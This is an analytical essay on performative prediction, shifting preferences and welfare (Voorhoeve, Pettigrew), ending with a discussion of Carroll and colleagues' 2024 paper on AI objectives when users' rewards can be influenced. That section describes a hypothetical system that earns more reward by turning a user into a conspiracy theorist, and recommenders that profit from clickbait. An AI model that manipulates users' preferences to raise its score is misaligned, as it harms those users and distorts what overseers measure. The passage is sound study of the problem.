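Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find the right figure in advance, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose half the town ignores the newspaper and support in that half stays at 40 per cent. Total support is then 0.35 + 0.25s, and the correct forecast is about 47 per cent, not 60.

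Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding traffic do, from "trackers", who do the same as others, like customers in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible. An announcement that the bank will fail could come true even if nobody had meant to withdraw money. That would not show that the forecaster knew what customers wanted before the announcement.

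*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon misapplied the mathematics and that what he needed to prove was really "protosociological" rather than mathematical. This seems right at least about continuity, which is an assumption about how people react. In a committee of ten, support can change only in steps of a tenth, and in a large town a forecast that passes 50 per cent might suddenly alarm the policy's opponents.

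### When re-fitting settles

Even if a correct forecast exists, repeated polling may never reach it. In each row of this table, 0.6 would be a correct forecast, and the newspaper starts by publishing 0.4. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

| Support after s is published | Figures published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.5s | 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 | Settles at 0.6 |
| 0.9 − 0.5s | 0.4, 0.7, 0.55, 0.625 | Settles at 0.6, from alternate sides |
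| 1.2 − s | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | Never settles |
| 1.5s − 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0 | Settles at 0 |

Each new poll multiplies the distance from 0.6 by the number in front of s, until the results reach 0 or 1. The distance shrinks if that number is between −1 and 1.

In the last row, 0 and 1 are also correct forecasts, and a newspaper that started by publishing 0.7 would end at 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that the fixed point reached by repeated re-fitting depends on accidents such as the starting point. The paper regards this as a possible advantage for AI forecasters, because a system that re-fits in this way doesn't select the fixed point to serve a goal. But an end point that depends on such accidents can't be described as what the town really wanted.

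A 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, also called *Performative Prediction*, extends the analysis from a single number to statistical models. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default might charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. The *loss* is a penalty for errors. In each round, the bank finds the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous settings produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles at a single point, wherever it starts, if

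*ε < γ / β.*

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones, and must be above zero. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the end point by at most εβ/γ. If the newspaper's loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, and in the original example ε is 0.5, so each poll halves the distance.

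Re-fitting is sure to settle when people react weakly enough to the standard. If they react more strongly, it may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it can also fail. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise. Re-fitting then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and no forecast matches the outcome it produces.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids even this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. In the example, the forecaster could publish 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. The outcomes would then average 0.5, almost exactly the average forecast. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes in this sense however people react, provided the outcomes stay within fixed limits and the forecasts don't change the information the forecaster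 starts from.

### The forecast that fits and the forecast that scores best

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, and *optimal* if it does at least as well as any other when each is judged on the data it would produce. The poll shows how the two can differ.

Suppose the newspaper counts each supporter as 1 and each opponent as 0, and scores its forecast s by the average squared error across residents. If a share p of residents supports the policy, the error is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s². When p is 0.3 + 0.5s, this simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1s. The stable forecast, 0.6, has an error of 0.24. If the newspaper announces that everybody supports the policy, the error falls to 0.20, even though actual support is 80 per cent. The false forecast scores better because it makes residents' views more uniform and so easier to predict.

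Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing error. *Learning* fits the data as they are, while *steering* changes the data to make them easier to fit. Measured against the town's original opinions, a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.6, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4. The forecast of 1 becomes the best one only by steering those opinions.

The gap between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close if people react weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where re-fitting converges on the worst solution. The same can happen in the town. If support is 0.1 + 0.8s, repeated polls settle at 0.5, where the error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Publishing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.1.

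Perdomo constructs a similar case in which the forecasts pass every reasonable statistical check against the data they produce but explain none of the variation in outcomes. Someone who saw only those data might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence.

Neither concept helps a researcher find out what the town thought at first. The stable forecast matches opinions that the newspaper has already changed, and the optimal one suits a newspaper that benefits from predictable readers. To find the original 40 per cent, the researcher would have to poll people before publication or poll a group that the news hadn't reached.

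A standard that is supposed to improve people's preferences doesn't have to match their present opinions. The newspaper might publish an estimate of how many residents would favour the policy if they understood it, and the estimate could be right even if most residents currently oppose the policy. But if they came to favour it after reading the estimate, the same bandwagon effect could be the cause.

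### Whose preferences should judge the change

Whether the move from 40 to 60 per cent is a distortion depends partly on why people moved. Some may have learned something, since their neighbours' support is weak evidence that the policy is sensible. Others may now want something different for its own sake. Their earlier and later selves may disagree about whether the change was good, and more facts won't necessarily settle the disagreement.

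Later preferences are most suspect when people have adjusted them to what they can get. Philosophers call these *adaptive preferences*, and Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A girl whose village has no school for girls may grow up with no wish for an education. If we judge only by the preferences she ends up with, the lack of a school has not made her worse off, and a government could improve people's lives by lowering their hopes.

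But we can't ignore every preference that someone has adapted to circumstances. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted her preferences too, and she has good reason to resent anyone who discounts her love of swimming. The girl's case differs from the runner's because the girl may never have had an earlier preference that we could consult instead. *When is Non-Ideal Theory Too Ideal?* argues that work on adaptive preferences considers only adults' needs and circumstances, and that children may lose out where their needs conflict with those of adults.

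In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that preference change is a problem even when it isn't caused by coercion, oppression or unduly limited circumstances. He is criticising Richard Arneson's full-information theory, on which a person's welfare is the satisfaction of their ideally informed preferences for themselves. Even these preferences can change over time.

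Voorhoeve separates *limited* preferences, which compare situations while the person's preferences stay the same, from *extended* preferences, which also compare different preferences one might have. A change in limited preferences alone needn't cause a problem. His example is a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but no longer likes fish when the day comes. She has wanted pleasure throughout, so we can compare dinners by the pleasure they would give her.

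People usually care about more than this. Someone devoted to a friend wants to stay devoted, and an artist may want to keep loving art. Voorhoeve therefore thinks a preference theory must include extended preferences. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would acquire a banker's values along the way. In this table, 0 is the worst life according to the preferences in question and 1 is the best. All the numbers except the 0.1 are Voorhoeve's.

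| Paul's life | Judged by the artist's preferences | Judged by the banker's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's preferences | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Successful banker with a banker's preferences | 0.3 | 1 |

The 0.8 means that the artist would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

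If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. As an artist, Paul would object that this leaves out his wish not to become someone who cares nothing for art. If we judge both lives by the preferences he has as an artist, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But once Paul is a banker, this standard implies that turning him back into an artist would benefit him, even though he no longer holds any of the values it relies on.

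A compromise has both faults to some degree. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for 30 years and a banker's for 10, and we weight them by time. The artist's life then scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and the banker's scores 0.475. Voorhoeve points out that on this approach, evening classes that revived Paul's taste for art would make him better off, even if he saw no value in them.

The first method also has the same problem as combining the scores of separate informed judges, because the artist's 0.8 and the banker's 1 are on different scales.

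Voorhoeve suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main projects. The list would include conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually object that a list doesn't fully respect each person's own view of their good. Voorhoeve answers that no preference theory can do so either once people's values change. That is a good reply, but someone still has to decide how much each item counts, and the artist and the banker would weigh money and art very differently.

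### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who is happy without children but knows that if he adopted a child, he would come to prefer being a parent. The suggestion that we ask which preferences he would prefer to have doesn't help if his answer changes too. Before adopting, he is glad to value his friends and volunteering above raising a child, and afterwards he would be glad that his priorities had changed.

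Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he explains that the present self decides for the group. It owes something to future selves because they will live with the results, and perhaps something to past selves if they made sacrifices for the present self. The present self should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values these selves give it.

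Suppose a childless woman rates staying childless at 7 and adopting at 3, but would rate parenthood at 9 once she had adopted. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a share w of the weight and her future self the rest, adopting is worth 3w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 6w. Staying childless is worth 7 whatever w is, because she would go on rating it at 7. So she should adopt if w is less than a third.

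Pettigrew doesn't say what the weights should be, though he allows that the present self may get somewhat more than the others. Whether the woman should adopt also depends on how we count selves. She shouldn't if her present self has just over half the weight and a single future self has the rest, but she should if each of the next 40 years has its own self with almost as much weight as the present one.

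The average has a more serious problem when an option creates people who are easy to please. Imagine a pill that would make the woman rate any life at 20. She finds the idea repulsive and rates taking it at 0. Even if her present self has 60 per cent of the weight, the pill wins by 8 to 7. We could give no weight to the self the pill would create, but we would then need a reason for treating her differently from the future parent, whom the choice would also create.

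Asking whether the later self approves doesn't separate these cases. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend some *nudges*, which influence people's choices without removing any options, by asking whether those people would be glad of the influence afterwards. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to pressure a reluctant man into adopting a child. The man comes to love the child and is glad when he learns what the government did. The nudge passes the test, but it still seems to violate his autonomy. The influence helped to produce his approval, as happens when someone approves of their own idealisation.

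### Eight objectives for an AI system

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for AI systems that people use repeatedly. In its model, each action can change the outside world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function gives the person's evaluation of what happens, and it changes with that state, so the designer has to decide which evaluations the system should try to maximise.

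In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but after one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob holds at the time of each exposure, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing counts as 0, the system scores higher by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

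They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the system | Can't aim for better preferences than those, and may still cause unwanted influence |
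| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often allows almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Limits what the system can do, and doesn't prevent quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it may change the person's preferences |
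| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The myopic objective may protect Bob, since converting him brings a benefit only at the third step, but it still favours clickbait, which brings an immediate benefit and makes users stop trusting the recommendations only later. A system that plans further ahead will take that loss of trust into account, but it may also find slower ways of influencing people that a short-sighted system would miss.

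ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by each set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without being made worse for another. This rules out converting Bob. But it would also stop a system from helping the childless woman to adopt, because she currently prefers the life she has. A policy can even fail because of preferences that only manipulation would produce, since the person could reach those too.

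Leaving people alone isn't a neutral baseline either. If nobody intervened, the girl whose village has no school would grow up without wanting an education. A policy that changed her mind might fail the test because of the preferences she would otherwise have had. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define and that a rule like theirs risks favouring it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either can cause undesirable influence or are too cautious for many uses. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice or which failures would be worst. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory that settles whose preferences count.

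They also point out that the same model, with the same numbers, can describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose the system teaches Bob the piano, which he hates at first and then loves. To tell whether the influence was legitimate, we would need to know things the model leaves out, such as whether the system deceived Bob, whether he could have stopped, and whether he now hears something in the music that he couldn't hear before.

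### What freezing the standard prevents

A designer could try to avoid the circle by fixing the standard before any influence begins. In the town, the newspaper would take one poll and publish 0.4 for ever. Support would rise to 50 per cent and stay there. Freezing the figure preserves an accurate record of the original opinions and stops support from reaching 60 per cent, but it doesn't prevent the first rise, because people still read the newspaper.

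The main advantage, which is clearer in Bob's case, is that the system gains nothing by making him easier to satisfy. If he starts with ordinary opinions and the system always uses his initial ratings, each exposure to conspiracy theories counts as −100, however much he would enjoy it later.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, the same rule rewards the system for keeping him one. If he lost interest, the system would score best by drawing him back in. Measuring again every year might not help, because if Bob were still under the system's influence, he would ask for more of the same.

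Following a fixed standard can still change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. A system that follows his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there, even though becoming a poet had ended his wish to be one.

A frozen standard also ignores good changes. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. She may simply be giving in to a craving. But she may have recovered, or learned that her strict diet was harming her. The assistant could allow for both possibilities by freezing her aim of being healthy while updating the facts about what serves it.

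That solution fails if Alice's aim itself has changed for good reasons. At 80, she might decide that eating what she likes with her friends matters more to her than living a little longer. She hasn't made a mistake about her health, and nobody has manipulated her. The assistant would still have to refuse if it followed a standard based on her corrected preferences at 40.

Pettigrew's discussion of temptation suggests a case where a temporary freeze makes more sense. At one o'clock, someone wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once online, he wants to spend thirty. After logging off, he again thinks that five would have been better. If he installs an app that logs him off after five minutes, it takes away an option while he wants it, but it overrules a preference that he rejects both before and after he has it.

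The new parent's preferences don't change back in this way, and Alice's may not either. If she had told the assistant at 40 never to accept a change of mind, the assistant would be enforcing the judgment of someone who had never been 80. If she had instead asked it to wait a week and check that she still meant it, it could refuse a passing craving and still let her change her aims.
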